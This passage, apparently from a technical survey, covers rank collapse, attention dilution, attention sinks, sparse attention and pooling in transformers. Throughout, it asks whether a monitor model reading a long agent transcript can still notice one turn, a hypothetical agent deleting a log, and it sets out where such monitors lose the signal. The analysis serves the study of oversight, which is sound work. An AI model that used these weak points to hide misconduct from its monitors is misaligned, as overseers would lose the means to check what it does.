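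A feed-forward layer multiplies $c$ by the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference. This loosens the bound and can slow the collapse, because small differences may grow again between rounds of attention. But the layer applies the same function to every token, so it can't separate two tokens whose vectors have become identical. In the tests on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, feed-forward layers without residual connections didn't seem to slow the collapse. Dong and colleagues caution that this is an unfair test, since removing the connections gave the layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

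### Causal and local masks

The proof of Dong and colleagues needs every token to put weight on every other, which excludes all models with a causal mask. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, treat the mask as a graph instead. They assume that the weight matrices stay bounded and that some central token can reach all others within $\rho$ steps. Every permitted weight is then at least some $\varepsilon > 0$, and after $t$ layers of attention alone the residual is at most

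$$C\,(1-\varepsilon^{\rho})^{t/\rho}$$

for some constant $C$. The decline is exponential and not doubly exponential, but it no longer depends on the tokens being similar at the start.

Under a causal mask, the central token is the first one, and $\rho$ is 1 because every later token can put weight on it directly. The first token can put weight only on itself, so its vector never takes in information from other tokens. In a network of attention alone, if all the other tokens converge to that vector, the last position ends up with no information about the rest of the text. Two transcripts that begin with the same token would then produce the same final vector, even if the rest of their text differed.

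A local mask, which lets each token put weight only on its neighbours, makes $\rho$ larger. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound shrinks by 10% per layer for $\rho = 1$ but only 0.5% for $\rho = 2$. A looser upper bound doesn't prove a slower collapse, so Wu and colleagues also measured the rate of collapse. They reduced BERT to its attention layers and ran 3,000 128-token Wikipedia excerpts through it with four masks. The residual fell exponentially with all of them, but more slowly with the local ones. Sharper attention also slowed the initial decline, especially without a local mask.

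Slowing the collapse across the whole input does little to preserve a single unusual token. In the chain of 1,000 turns, turn 600 loses its distinctness long before the whole chain becomes uniform. A local mask with evenly spread weights would have the same effect.

### Normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales each token by its own factor, so its scaling can't be folded into a weight matrix, which treats all tokens alike. Dong and colleagues also claimed that layer normalisation plays no role, but their argument relies on this folding and so doesn't hold.

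Wu and colleagues give an example with two tokens, each a vector of length 1 in the plane. The mask is causal, and the second token always averages both tokens with equal weight. The value matrix keeps a vector's first number and adds $w$ times that number to the second, with $w = 2$ here. Let the first token be $(0, 1)$, which the layer doesn't change, and the second $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Averaging moves the second token towards the first, to $(-0.25, 0.07)$. The value matrix then turns it into $(-0.25, -0.43)$, which is the original vector at half its length. Normalisation restores the full length, so the two tokens stay 150 degrees apart at any depth. Without normalisation, the second token would shrink and drift until it coincided with the first.

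More generally, they proved that a causal attention network with normalisation can have stable states of every rank from one to full if its value matrices are suitable. With other value matrices, such as pure rotations, exponential collapse still occurs under mild conditions on the input. In simulations, the higher-rank states attracted only inputs that started fairly close to them. So normalisation allows tokens to stay distinct but doesn't ensure it. In tests, though, adding normalisation alone to a randomly initialised BERT kept the residual well above zero.

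### Scaled residual connections and doubly stochastic attention

*Lambda-Skip Connections* (Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the old vector by a number $\lambda$ before adding it. For a network with normalisation, the paper derives how large $\lambda$ must be to limit the loss per layer. To guarantee that no layer removes more than half of the residual, $\lambda$ must exceed $S\sqrt{n}$, where $S$ is the size of the value matrix and $n$ is the number of tokens. With $S = 1$, this bound is about 11 for a text of 128 tokens and 316 for one of 100,000, whereas the standard value of $\lambda$ is 1. A network with $\lambda = 316$ would hardly change its tokens. The guarantee also requires a minimum starting residual, which grows with depth.

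They acknowledge that the condition is too strict, and much smaller values of $\lambda$ prevented collapse in their tests on ALBERT and on Mamba-2, a language model that uses a recurrent mechanism in place of attention. In one test, Mamba-2 collapsed even with $\lambda = 1$ after they removed its gates without retraining it. The gates multiply each layer's output by a factor computed from that layer's input. Mamba-2 didn't collapse with its gates and normalisation in place, so the result is evidence of a risk in redesigning a network, not of a fault in the original.

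In ordinary attention, the weights that a token gives sum to one, but the weights it receives can have any total. Doubly stochastic attention uses Sinkhorn's algorithm to rescale the rows and columns of the weight matrix in turn until each row and column sums to one, so that no token can dominate the average. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026) show in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* that for small scores this still gives a cubic recursion, and hence a doubly exponential collapse of token differences in an attention-only network.

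In trained networks, the advantage of Sinkhorn normalisation over softmax varies by task. Lapenna and colleagues multiplied attention matrices from successive layers and measured how close the products were to rank one. In full transformers, Sinkhorn normalisation preserved more rank than softmax on 98.6% of sampled paths for a news-classification task, 78.8% for photographs of cats and dogs, and 65.5% for handwritten digits. When they measured the token representations instead, Sinkhorn normalisation had a clear advantage only on the news task.

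Their models had no causal mask. Models that generate text use one, so they would need a modified version of the method. Under a causal mask, the first token puts all its weight on itself. If the weights each token receives must also sum to one, no later token can put any weight on the first. The same then applies to the second token, and so on, until every token can put weight only on itself and attention moves no information between tokens.

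### Token similarity in trained models

Researchers usually track collapse in trained models by the cosine similarity between token vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. This measure can rise even when the tokens remain just as different. For example, adding $(10, 10)$ to both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ raises their similarity from 0 to 0.995 but leaves the residual unchanged. The effective rank, which is higher when a matrix's content is spread more evenly over more directions, also falls here, from 2 to 1.2.

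Wu and colleagues found that tokens became more similar with depth in pretrained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT, but the token matrix kept its full rank. Its smallest singular value, which would be zero if the matrix had lost rank, stayed clearly positive.

The best evidence for a partial collapse comes from Masumura and Taki (2025), *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*. They trained GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia articles and a vision transformer on small photographs, both with residual connections and feed-forward layers. In every layer they examined, the most common similarity between two tokens was 1.0, so many tokens had lined up in groups, though not all in one group. They then changed the attention mechanism so that each layer carries over part of the previous layer's scores, and the peak at 1.0 disappeared. GPT-2's perplexity, which measures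 how badly a model predicts the next token, improved from 20.85 to 19.61. They also changed the strength of the residual connections, so the gain isn't necessarily due to the greater variety of tokens.

Measurements on larger language models are less consistent. *OrthoRank* (2025) covers five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Tokens at positions 91 to 100 grew more similar to the first token from layer to layer, but their similarity to the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend. If all tokens were converging on one direction, both similarities should rise. The first token is unusual because it attracts a large share of attention in many models.

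*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports something closer to a general collapse in Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The covariance between tokens generally rose with depth, and the effective rank fell or stayed low in the later layers. The effect was stronger in a version of Mistral 7B also trained to produce vectors for document search. But covariance also rises when vectors merely get longer, and a single token with a very long vector can lower the effective rank while the others stay distinct. So these figures are compatible with those from the Llama models.

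*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (Kalvakolanu, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.61 at layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2. That would be well short of collapse, but the figure comes from a small set of sentences, and the paper's effective rank for the same layer is 4.21 in one experiment and 3.16 in another.

### The rank of the attention matrix

Some papers use "rank collapse" to describe the attention matrix, which holds the weights, rather than the token representations. *When Attention Collapses* (Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) describes the theorem of Dong and colleagues as a result about the attention matrix, but the theorem concerns the network's output. The paper measures the matrix's approximate rank, defined as the number of directions needed to capture 90% of its squared size, and averages it over 100 texts of 100 tokens. This rank was close to one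 in 22 of the last 24 layers of GPT-2 XLarge and in about half of the 1,024 heads of Llama 3 8B.

When every token uses the same attention weights, the attention matrix has rank one and the head gives every token the same average. A single layer of such heads would make all tokens identical if there were no residual connections. With these connections, each head adds the same vector to every token, which leaves the residual unchanged, as in the example with $(10, 10)$. This may raise the cosine similarity, but it doesn't erase the differences between tokens. Sanyal and colleagues also found that many of these matrices have nearly all their weight in one column, so the tokens mostly copy from one position instead of averaging evenly over the text.

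The reverse case is possible too. If three tokens are identical, a causal mask gives them the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has full rank, although the representations have collapsed completely.

In one experiment, the rank of a layer's attention matrix was a poor guide to how useful the layer was. Sanyal and colleagues tested whether low-rank attention means wasted capacity by building four-layer models from parts of a trained 12-layer GPT-2 and training them further. The model built from the last four layers, whose attention was close to rank one, reached a loss of 3.23, hardly better than the 3.25 of a model with random starting weights. But the model built from the first four layers, with an average rank of 8.4, only reached 3.22. The middle layers did best, at 3.19.

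### How far the theorem applies to deployed models

The theorem explains why a deep transformer needs residual connections or a substitute for them. Masumura and Taki trained small vision transformers without them, and accuracy on a ten-class task fell from 64% with two layers to 49% with eight and 10%, the level of chance, with twelve. These results alone can't establish rank collapse as the cause, because residual connections also keep gradients from vanishing during training. Dong and colleagues separated the two effects by training a single layer to move two points along two arcs of a circle. Once the layer made almost no errors, they applied it repeatedly. Without residual connections or a feed-forward layer, the two points merged, although training had succeeded. The effect was hardly visible in wider versions of the network, which had larger weights.

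The doubly exponential rate doesn't carry over to deployed models, which have residual connections, normalisation and usually a causal mask. There is no good evidence that the tokens of such a model become identical with depth. Researchers do measure partial similarity, but it matters less for a monitor than it might seem. In the example with $(10, 10)$, normalising the two vectors to length 1 reduces the distance between them from 1.41 to 0.095. A difference of that size survives rounding to 16 bits, and a probe can subtract the common vector and enlarge what is left. Turn 600 would be lost only if its difference from the surrounding turns were far smaller, or lay in a direction that the later layers had removed.

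Most of these measurements come from short texts. Dong and Wu used 128 tokens, and the Llama comparisons cover only positions up to 100. These results are informative about depth, but they can't show what happens to one turn among 100,000 tokens.

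## Attention spread over a growing number of tokens

Softmax weights sum to one, so each token added to the transcript slightly reduces the weight on turn 600. This happens within a single attention layer, so it is caused by the transcript's length rather than the number of layers.

### The weight on one relevant token

Suppose one token's score exceeds the scores of all others by $\Delta$, and the others tie. Softmax then gives that token the weight

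$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. With $\Delta = 10$, the token counts as much as 22,000 ordinary ones. It gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and about 2% among a million. This decline is attention dilution. To hold half the weight, the token needs a gap of $\log(n-1)$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens, 11.5 for 100,000 and 13.8 for a million. Every tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the gap it needs.

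A relevant passage usually has more than one token, which reduces dilution. If all 100 tokens of turn 600 had a gap of 10, the turn would get 96% of the weight in the 100,000-token transcript. One such token would get the same weight in a 1,000-token text, because it would also make up 0.1% of the total. Dilution is a problem only when the relevant material doesn't grow in proportion to the rest of the text.

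Ordinary tokens don't all have the same score, however, and this variation reduces the weight left for a high-scoring token. If their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the sum of their exponentials is about 7.4 times what it would be if they all had the average score. A single token scoring 10 above that average then gets 2.9% of the weight among 100,000 tokens, compared with 18% under the formula for ties.

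Information can survive a small attention weight. At a weight of 2%, the attention head's output contains the relevant token's value vector scaled by 0.02, plus an average over a million others. If the entries of those other vectors were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, their average would vary by only about 0.001, and a contribution of 0.02 would stand out. But irrelevant passages resemble one another, and some resemble the relevant one, so their value vectors don't cancel out as fully.

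### Limits on the score gap

A model could avoid dilution if $\Delta$ kept growing with the length of the input. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that it can't. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its starting vectors lie in a bounded region. Attention takes averages, which never leave such a region, and the feed-forward layers are continuous functions, which turn one bounded region into another. The scores therefore have a lowest and a highest possible value that don't depend on $n$. If these differ by $\delta$, no token can have a weight above

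$$\frac{1}{n}\, e^{\delta/\theta}$$

The temperature $\theta$ divides all scores before softmax and is 1 in ordinary attention. Once the input is long enough, every weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

The input length at which attention must become diffuse depends on $\delta$, the spread of a head's scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in two versions of Gemma, an open model from Google, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.7 in the smaller version and 5.8 in the larger. A head with a spread of 5.7 can put at most 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens and 0.3% on any one of 100,000. But the widest spread was 14.8 in the smaller model, which would still allow a weight of 72% on one of a million tokens, and 32.7 in the larger. So although the theorem guarantees that attention eventually becomes diffuse, a few heads with large spreads could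 still concentrate it at realistic lengths.

In a small experiment, a network with one attention head was trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the head's attention was spread out raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%. Sharpening attention has limited value partly because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score in large sets, and a lower temperature then moves weight towards that item.

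### Representational collapse

Barbero and colleagues proved that repeating the last token of a long input hardly changes the final vector, which dilution also explains. Both versions end in the same token, so the residual connection in the first layer contributes the same vector to each. The attention step averages over the same tokens in both, except that the longer version includes one extra token, whose weight shrinks as $1/n$. The two final positions therefore enter the second layer with nearly the same vector, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

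The proof needs both of its assumptions. If the last tokens differed, the residual connections could carry the difference to the output. If positional information didn't fade with distance, moving the final token by one place could change its scores with all earlier tokens. Barbero and colleagues give an example in which the scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one sequence and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other. The absolute differences between the two sequences' attention weights sum to 0.92 however long the sequences get.

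Once the two vectors are close enough, rounding makes them identical. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to count the 1s in a sequence and compared its final-layer vectors for sequences that differed by a single 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was close to the rounding error. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a similar test where the model had to copy a sequence of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

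Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, missed a zero at the end of a row of about 300 ones but had much less trouble with a zero at the start. It also did better when given a hint to check carefully, or when the row alternated ones and zeros instead of repeating ones. In counting tasks, its errors grew quickly with input length, and it answered "100" so often that Barbero and colleagues suspected it was estimating instead of counting.

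These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the counting task tests the theorem more directly than the copying task does. When the model counts ones, the longer row repeats the last token of the shorter one, which is the case the theorem covers. In the copying task, a row that ends in a zero and a row of ones have different last tokens, so the theorem doesn't predict that the model will confuse them.

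Counting is also difficult for a reason that doesn't depend on length. Without a causal mask or positional information, attention's output depends only on the proportion of each token in the input. The sequences 10 and 1100 therefore produce the same vectors, because half the tokens in each are ones. A causal mask and positional information make it possible to tell such sequences apart, but the model still has to learn to count with them.

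### How early and late tokens reach the output

In graph networks, over-squashing means that a node's output becomes insensitive to a distant node because too much information has to pass through too narrow a path. Barbero and colleagues applied the idea to causal transformers, where everything that affects the answer must end up in the vector at the last position. They asked how much this final vector $y_n$ changes when the starting vector $v_i$ of token $i$ changes slightly. For a network of $L$ layers, they derived an upper bound:

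$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{i \le k_1 \le \dots \le k_{L-1} \le n} \bar\alpha_{n,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar\alpha_{k_1,i}$$

Each term of the sum corresponds to a path from token $i$ to the last position. At every layer, the path either stays where it is or jumps to a later token. The factors $\bar\alpha$ are the attention weights along the path, with an extra amount from the residual connection for staying in place.

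Earlier tokens have far more paths to the output than later ones. In a network of three layers and 1,000 positions, the first token has 500,500 paths, the 600th has 80,601 and the last has one. These counts exaggerate the advantage of earlier tokens, because each weight on a path may be tiny. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, and there are no residual connections, the contributions can be calculated directly. An equal share of the final vector would be 0.1% per token, but after two layers the first token contributes 0.75%, the 600th contributes 0.05% and the last contributes 0.0001%.

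In practice, the last tokens do much better than this, because residual connections preserve them and training teaches models to favour recent text. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the two effects partly explain why language models find facts more easily near the beginning or end of an input than in the middle. Turn 600 of 1,000 would benefit from neither. But their bound is only an upper limit on a token's influence, and its derivation treats the attention weights as fixed although they depend on the input.

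### Attention sinks

Many heads in trained models put most of their weight on the first token, called an attention sink, which is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing between tokens. The marker has a very small value vector, so a head that puts its weight there adds almost nothing to the other tokens, and the residual connections carry those tokens forward nearly unchanged. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the marker and has almost no effect.

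If sinks protect against excessive mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and both predictions held. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their weight on average was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. In a separate test, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues trained small models on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent with a context length of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones.

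Their most direct experiment is harder to interpret. They replaced one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further to other tokens when they removed the marker. However, removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. In small models trained with it always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so some of the extra spread in Gemma could come from similar damage.

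The same paper connects representational collapse with rank collapse, the convergence of all tokens in one input. When an input repeats its last token, the causal mask ensures that the second-to-last position holds the same vector as the last position of the input without the repeat. Comparing the two inputs therefore only requires comparing the last two positions of the longer one. If the whole token matrix is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the matrix in which every row is the average, then each of those two vectors is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the average, so they are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Rank collapse thus implies representational collapse. The reverse doesn't hold, since four tokens with the values 0, 10, 5 and 5 have collapsed in the last two positions but not overall.

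*FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) treats sinks as a problem and uses "attention dilution" in a second sense, for attention weight that goes to sinks and favoured positions instead of content. In a 4,096-token conversation, Qwen2.5-7B with standard fine-tuning gave 30.1% of its attention to five tokens and only 13.5% to the prompts and tool outputs it was supposed to use. The method first trains a small temporary adapter on each example, then updates the main model with the adapter in place. During training, it also lets the prompts and tool outputs attend to one another in both directions. The share of attention going to content rose to 41.4%. Accuracy on BABILong, which hides facts in long stories, improved by 14.2 points at 4,000 tokens and 9.6 at 32,000.

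The two views are compatible, because a sink lowers the weights on all other tokens by the same factor. This makes the head's output smaller but doesn't change the ratio of relevant to irrelevant content. A model seems to need some way for a head to do nothing, and a sink is only one option. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes earlier work on a 15-billion-parameter model in which a gate on each head's output cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark at 128,000 tokens, against 31.7 without the gate. Gating did not have this effect on sinks in the paper's own tests, but those models had only about a million parameters.

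### Retrieval from a million tokens

The most detailed measurements of dilution come from Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They gave a language model up to 10,000 short documents, about a million tokens, each labeled with a random four-digit code. The model had to produce the code of the document that answered a query. Their model, BlockSearch, is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on inputs of 256 documents and tested it with 400 queries on each of three datasets. The score is Recall@1, the percentage of queries for which the model's first choice was correct.

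They compared BlockSearch with a dense retriever, a model that turns the query and each document into a single vector and picks the document whose vector is closest to the query's. A dense retriever applies no softmax across the documents, so its attention can't dilute as their number grows. The table gives results on two of the datasets, including those for three modifications of BlockSearch, which the rest of this section explains, and for MSA-4B, a larger model with long-context training.

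| Method | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 2,500 | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 documents | HotpotQA, 2,500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 52.8 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 92.2 | 79.5 |
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 43.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 64.2 | 0.5 |
| with learned sink | 96.5 | 45.2 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 58.0 | 1.0 |
| with scores scaled by $\log n$ | 95.5 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 96.5 | 85.8 | 56.8 |
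| with document selection | 96.0 | 50.7 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 91.8 | 78.5 |
| with scaling and selection | 95.5 | 50.0 | 20.5 | 97.5 | 90.8 | 72.5 |
| MSA-4B | 93.8 | 42.2 | 16.0 | 97.0 | 90.8 | 75.5 |

(For some of the runs with scaled scores, the paper's text gives figures that differ from its table by up to two points.)

Attention accounts for only part of the decline. The full collection contains 24 deceptively similar documents for each query. The smaller collections contain all the right answers and a random selection of the rest, so at 500 documents there are on average only 0.25 of these similar documents per query. The larger collections are therefore harder as well as longer, and the dense retriever's drop to 20.2 on MS MARCO reflects this. The clearest evidence of an attention problem is on HotpotQA, where the dense retriever still finds 79.5% and BlockSearch finds almost nothing.

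Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-flash on MS MARCO and take its drop from 95.0 to 16.2 as a sign that the collapse is general. But Gemini's scores stay within five points of the dense retriever's at every size, so nearly all of its decline could come from the harder collections.

The design of BlockSearch rules out some other explanations. Tokens in a document can attend only within that document, so documents don't mix at any layer. Only the query attends to the whole collection. Position numbers restart with each document and the query's position is fixed, so the distance between the query and the documents doesn't increase as the collection grows.

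At layer 19, where the model begins to settle on a code, Gollapudi and colleagues measured attention in the six heads that perform retrieval. The share of attention on the correct document fell from 82% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. The natural logarithm of its odds relative to all other documents combined fell by 7.94. The 20-fold increase in documents accounts for $\log 20 = 3.00$ of that drop, and would alone have reduced the share to about 19%. The remaining 4.94 came from a drop in the correct document's score relative to the others.

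The right document's keys hardly depend on the size of the collection, since its tokens can't attend to other documents. The drop in its score must therefore come from a change in the query vector. Earlier layers probably mixed irrelevant content into the query, which made it a worse match for the right document. If so, dilution in one layer causes further losses in the next, and the simple formula understates the total effect.

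The layer's output shrank by only 36%, but its content changed. The right document's contribution fell from 91% of the output's length to 1%, and the outputs for different queries became much more alike. Individual heads still held some usable information. With 5,000 documents, at least one head at this layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, while the model gave the correct code for only 18.8%. With 10,000 documents, the share of queries for which at least one head ranked the right document first fell to 8%. (One row of the paper's results table puts this share near 100% at every size, which contradicts the detailed analysis.) To use this information, a readout would also need a way to select the right head for each query.

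MSA-4B shows that a collapse at a million tokens can be avoided. It has about seven times as many parameters as BlockSearch, had far more training on long inputs and uses a form of sparse attention, so its result doesn't show which of these matters most.

### Scaling the scores with length

Gollapudi and colleagues first tried a learned sink, an extra constant in the softmax denominator. It barely helped, as expected, since it doesn't change the ratios between the documents' attention weights.

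Scalable-Softmax, or SSMax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies every score by $s \log n$, where $s$ is a number the model learns. A gap of $\Delta$ becomes $s\Delta \log n$, and its exponential is $n^{s\Delta}$. The weight on the relevant token is then

$$w = \frac{n^{s\Delta}}{n^{s\Delta} + n - 1} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{1 - s\Delta}}$$

If $s\Delta$ is greater than 1, the weight approaches 1 as the input grows. With $s\Delta = 1.2$, it is 91% at 100,000 tokens and 94% at a million. If $s\Delta$ is below 1, the weight still falls towards zero. With $s\Delta = 0.8$, it is 9% at 100,000 tokens and 6% at a million. With SSMax, the gap $\Delta$ therefore only has to exceed a fixed threshold, $1/s$, rather than grow with the input length.

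The method can discard evidence that is only slightly stronger than its surroundings. If a transcript contains fifty mildly suspicious turns, each with a gap below the threshold, their combined weight shrinks as the transcript grows, even though together they might justify an alarm. SSMax also magnifies ranking errors, because an irrelevant token that scores higher than the relevant one gains a larger advantage as $n$ grows. Something like this seems to have happened in BlockSearch, where SSMax raised the right document's score in large collections but raised the other documents' scores more. With 10,000 documents from MS MARCO, the right one still received only 1.9% of the weight, compared with 0.2% without SSMax. Recall on the same documents rose from 0.2% to 16.5%.

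### Giving weak tokens a weight of zero

A different approach replaces softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use a family of such functions called $\alpha$-entmax, which gives token $i$ with score $z_i$ the weight

$$p_i = \big[(\alpha - 1)\, z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets with the plus sign replace negative numbers with zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes ordinary softmax.

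With $\alpha = 2$, each weight is $z_i - \tau$ where that is positive and 0 otherwise. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the sparse function sets $\tau$ to 1 and gives 1, 0 and 0. Adding a million tokens with scores of up to 1 would not change these weights, so weak tokens cause no dilution. Sparse weights also reduce over-squashing. If each token attends to at most $s$ others, the number of paths through $L$ layers grows as $s^L$ instead of $n^L$. Sparse weights can also prevent representational collapse, although Vasylenko and colleagues prove this only for some inputs.

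The risk is that a useful token can get zero weight. In the example, where $\alpha = 2$, this happens to any token that scores more than 1 below the highest. Such a token also gets no gradient through that head, so training can't directly correct the omission. The problem grows with length because the highest score tends to lie further above the rest when there are more scores. For random scores from a normal distribution, the expected range grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, so a fixed threshold rule can become too strict on long inputs.

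Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by $\delta + \beta (\log n)^{\gamma}$ before applying the function, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ learned separately for each head. A negative $\gamma$ makes attention less sharp as the input grows, whereas SSMax makes it sharper. When they let each head of a small language model learn its own scaling, the results differed clearly between heads, and $\log n$ was a poor fit for many of them. Some heads evidently need to focus on a single token while others need to take in many, so no single scaling rule will suit them all.

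On a synthetic task in which the model has to recall the values that belong to given keys, their method was 95.3% accurate at 65,000 tokens after training on only 64. The extrapolation is impressive, but irrelevant tokens in a synthetic task may be much easier to reject than the ordinary turns of a real conversation. How the model handles position also matters. ALiBi, a common scheme, lowers each score in proportion to the token's distance. With softmax, this reduces the weight of distant tokens, but with a sparse function it can push every token beyond a certain distance below the threshold. A head near the end of the transcript would then give turn 600 no weight.

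### Choosing documents before attending

Document-level sparse attention reduces $n$ itself. In the version that Gollapudi and colleagues tested, the first layers read the whole collection. At layer 16, the model sums each document's highest attention score from every head, and only the 256 documents with the highest totals go on to the later layers. With 10,000 documents, recall came within about one and a half points of the dense retriever's on MS MARCO and HotpotQA. Part of the success may come from keeping 256 documents, the same number the model saw in training.

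A document that isn't selected can't affect the answer, because the later layers have no access to it. The right document was not selected in 3.8% of MS MARCO queries without SSMax and in 6.5% with it. Enlarging the selection to 1,024 documents recovered at most five percentage points.

The documents in this test are also independent of each other, unlike the turns of a transcript. If the programmer had asked in turn 598 for the deletion in turn 600, selecting turn 600 without turn 598 would make a harmless action look like misconduct.

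Document selection works only as well as the scores it uses. On LIMIT, where a query such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?" matches a biography almost word for word, SSMax with document selection found a right answer among 10,000 biographies for 13.5% of queries, compared with 2.9% for the dense retriever and 1.3% for SSMax alone. On OBLIQ, where the connection is indirect (for instance, two mathematical problems that share a way of reasoning), the same combination retrieved at most 0.7% of the right documents with its first choice, and the dense retriever at most 1.4%. Both results are very poor, even though a perfect system would reach only around 10% because each query has about ten right answers. A monitor often has to find indirect matches, since a turn that deletes a log may share no words with a general description of misconduct.

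## Pooling a long text or image into one vector

The dense retriever in the previous section avoids attention dilution across documents, but it must first compress each document into one vector. Image networks compress their inputs in much the same way, and a few small grids of numbers can show what gets lost.

### Mean and maximum pooling in images

An image network computes feature maps, grids of numbers recording how strongly a pattern, such as an edge, appears at each position. A pooling layer replaces each small block of a map, often two by two, with one number. The blocks [0, 0, 0, 8] and [2, 2, 2, 2] both have a mean of 2, so mean pooling makes a single strong response indistinguishable from a uniform weak one. Max pooling distinguishes these blocks, giving 8 and 2, but it also gives 8 for both [8, 0, 0, 0] and [8, 8, 8, 8], so it loses the location and number of peaks.

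Networks usually pool several times. Five rounds shrink a map of 224 by 224 positions to 7 by 7, so each remaining number summarises 1,024 original ones. Mean pooling reduces a lone 8 among zeros to 0.008, while max pooling keeps the 8 but loses its location within a square 32 positions wide. Noise also inflates the maximum. If the 1,024 values were random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest would typically be about 3.2.

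A network can name the main object in a photograph without keeping its position, but it needs the position to outline the object. U-Net, a 2015 design for outlining cells in microscope images, preserves the position with skip connections. The first half of the network pools the image down to a coarse map, and the second half enlarges the map again. At each size, a skip connection copies the map from before pooling into the matching layer of the second half. That layer can then use the coarse map to recognise what is in an area and the copied map to locate it exactly.

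Skip connections help because an outline has a value for every pixel, so it can store the recovered detail at each location. A text embedding is a single vector for the whole text, with no separate values for each part of it.

### The distance between a text and its sentences

An embedding usually has several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and a search engine ranks texts by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. Most embedding models produce the embedding by averaging the last layer's token vectors or by using the vector of one special token that attends to all the others.

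Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, worked out how far a pooled vector must be from the sentences it represents. They treat a text as $k$ unit-length sentence vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and pool them with a plain mean, $\mu$. They measure diversity with $C_{\text{pair}}$, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) over all pairs of sentences. $C_{\text{mean}}$ is the average cosine distance from the sentences to the pooled vector.

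The squared length of $\mu$ contains $k$ products of a sentence with itself, each equal to 1, and $k(k-1)$ products of two different sentences, which average $1 - C_{\text{pair}}$:

$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = \frac{k + k(k-1)(1 - C_{\text{pair}})}{k^2} = 1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\, C_{\text{pair}}$$

The cosine between a sentence and the pooled vector is $v_i \cdot \mu / \lVert\mu\rVert$. Averaging over the sentences turns $v_i$ into $\mu$, so the average cosine is $\mu \cdot \mu / \lVert\mu\rVert$, which is just $\lVert\mu\rVert$. Therefore

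$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\, C_{\text{pair}}}$$

If ten sentence vectors are mutually orthogonal (all cosines between them are zero), each has a cosine of 0.32 with the pooled vector. That cosine falls to 0.10 for a hundred sentences and 0.03 for a thousand.

Whether a cosine of 0.10 is high enough to find the right text depends on the cosines of the other texts. Suppose a query exactly matches one of the hundred sentences, and the vectors of all unrelated texts point in random directions in 1,024 dimensions. Their cosines with the query then have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so about seven out of 10,000 unrelated texts would outrank the right one by chance. If the right text had ten sentences and a cosine of 0.32, practically none would outrank it.

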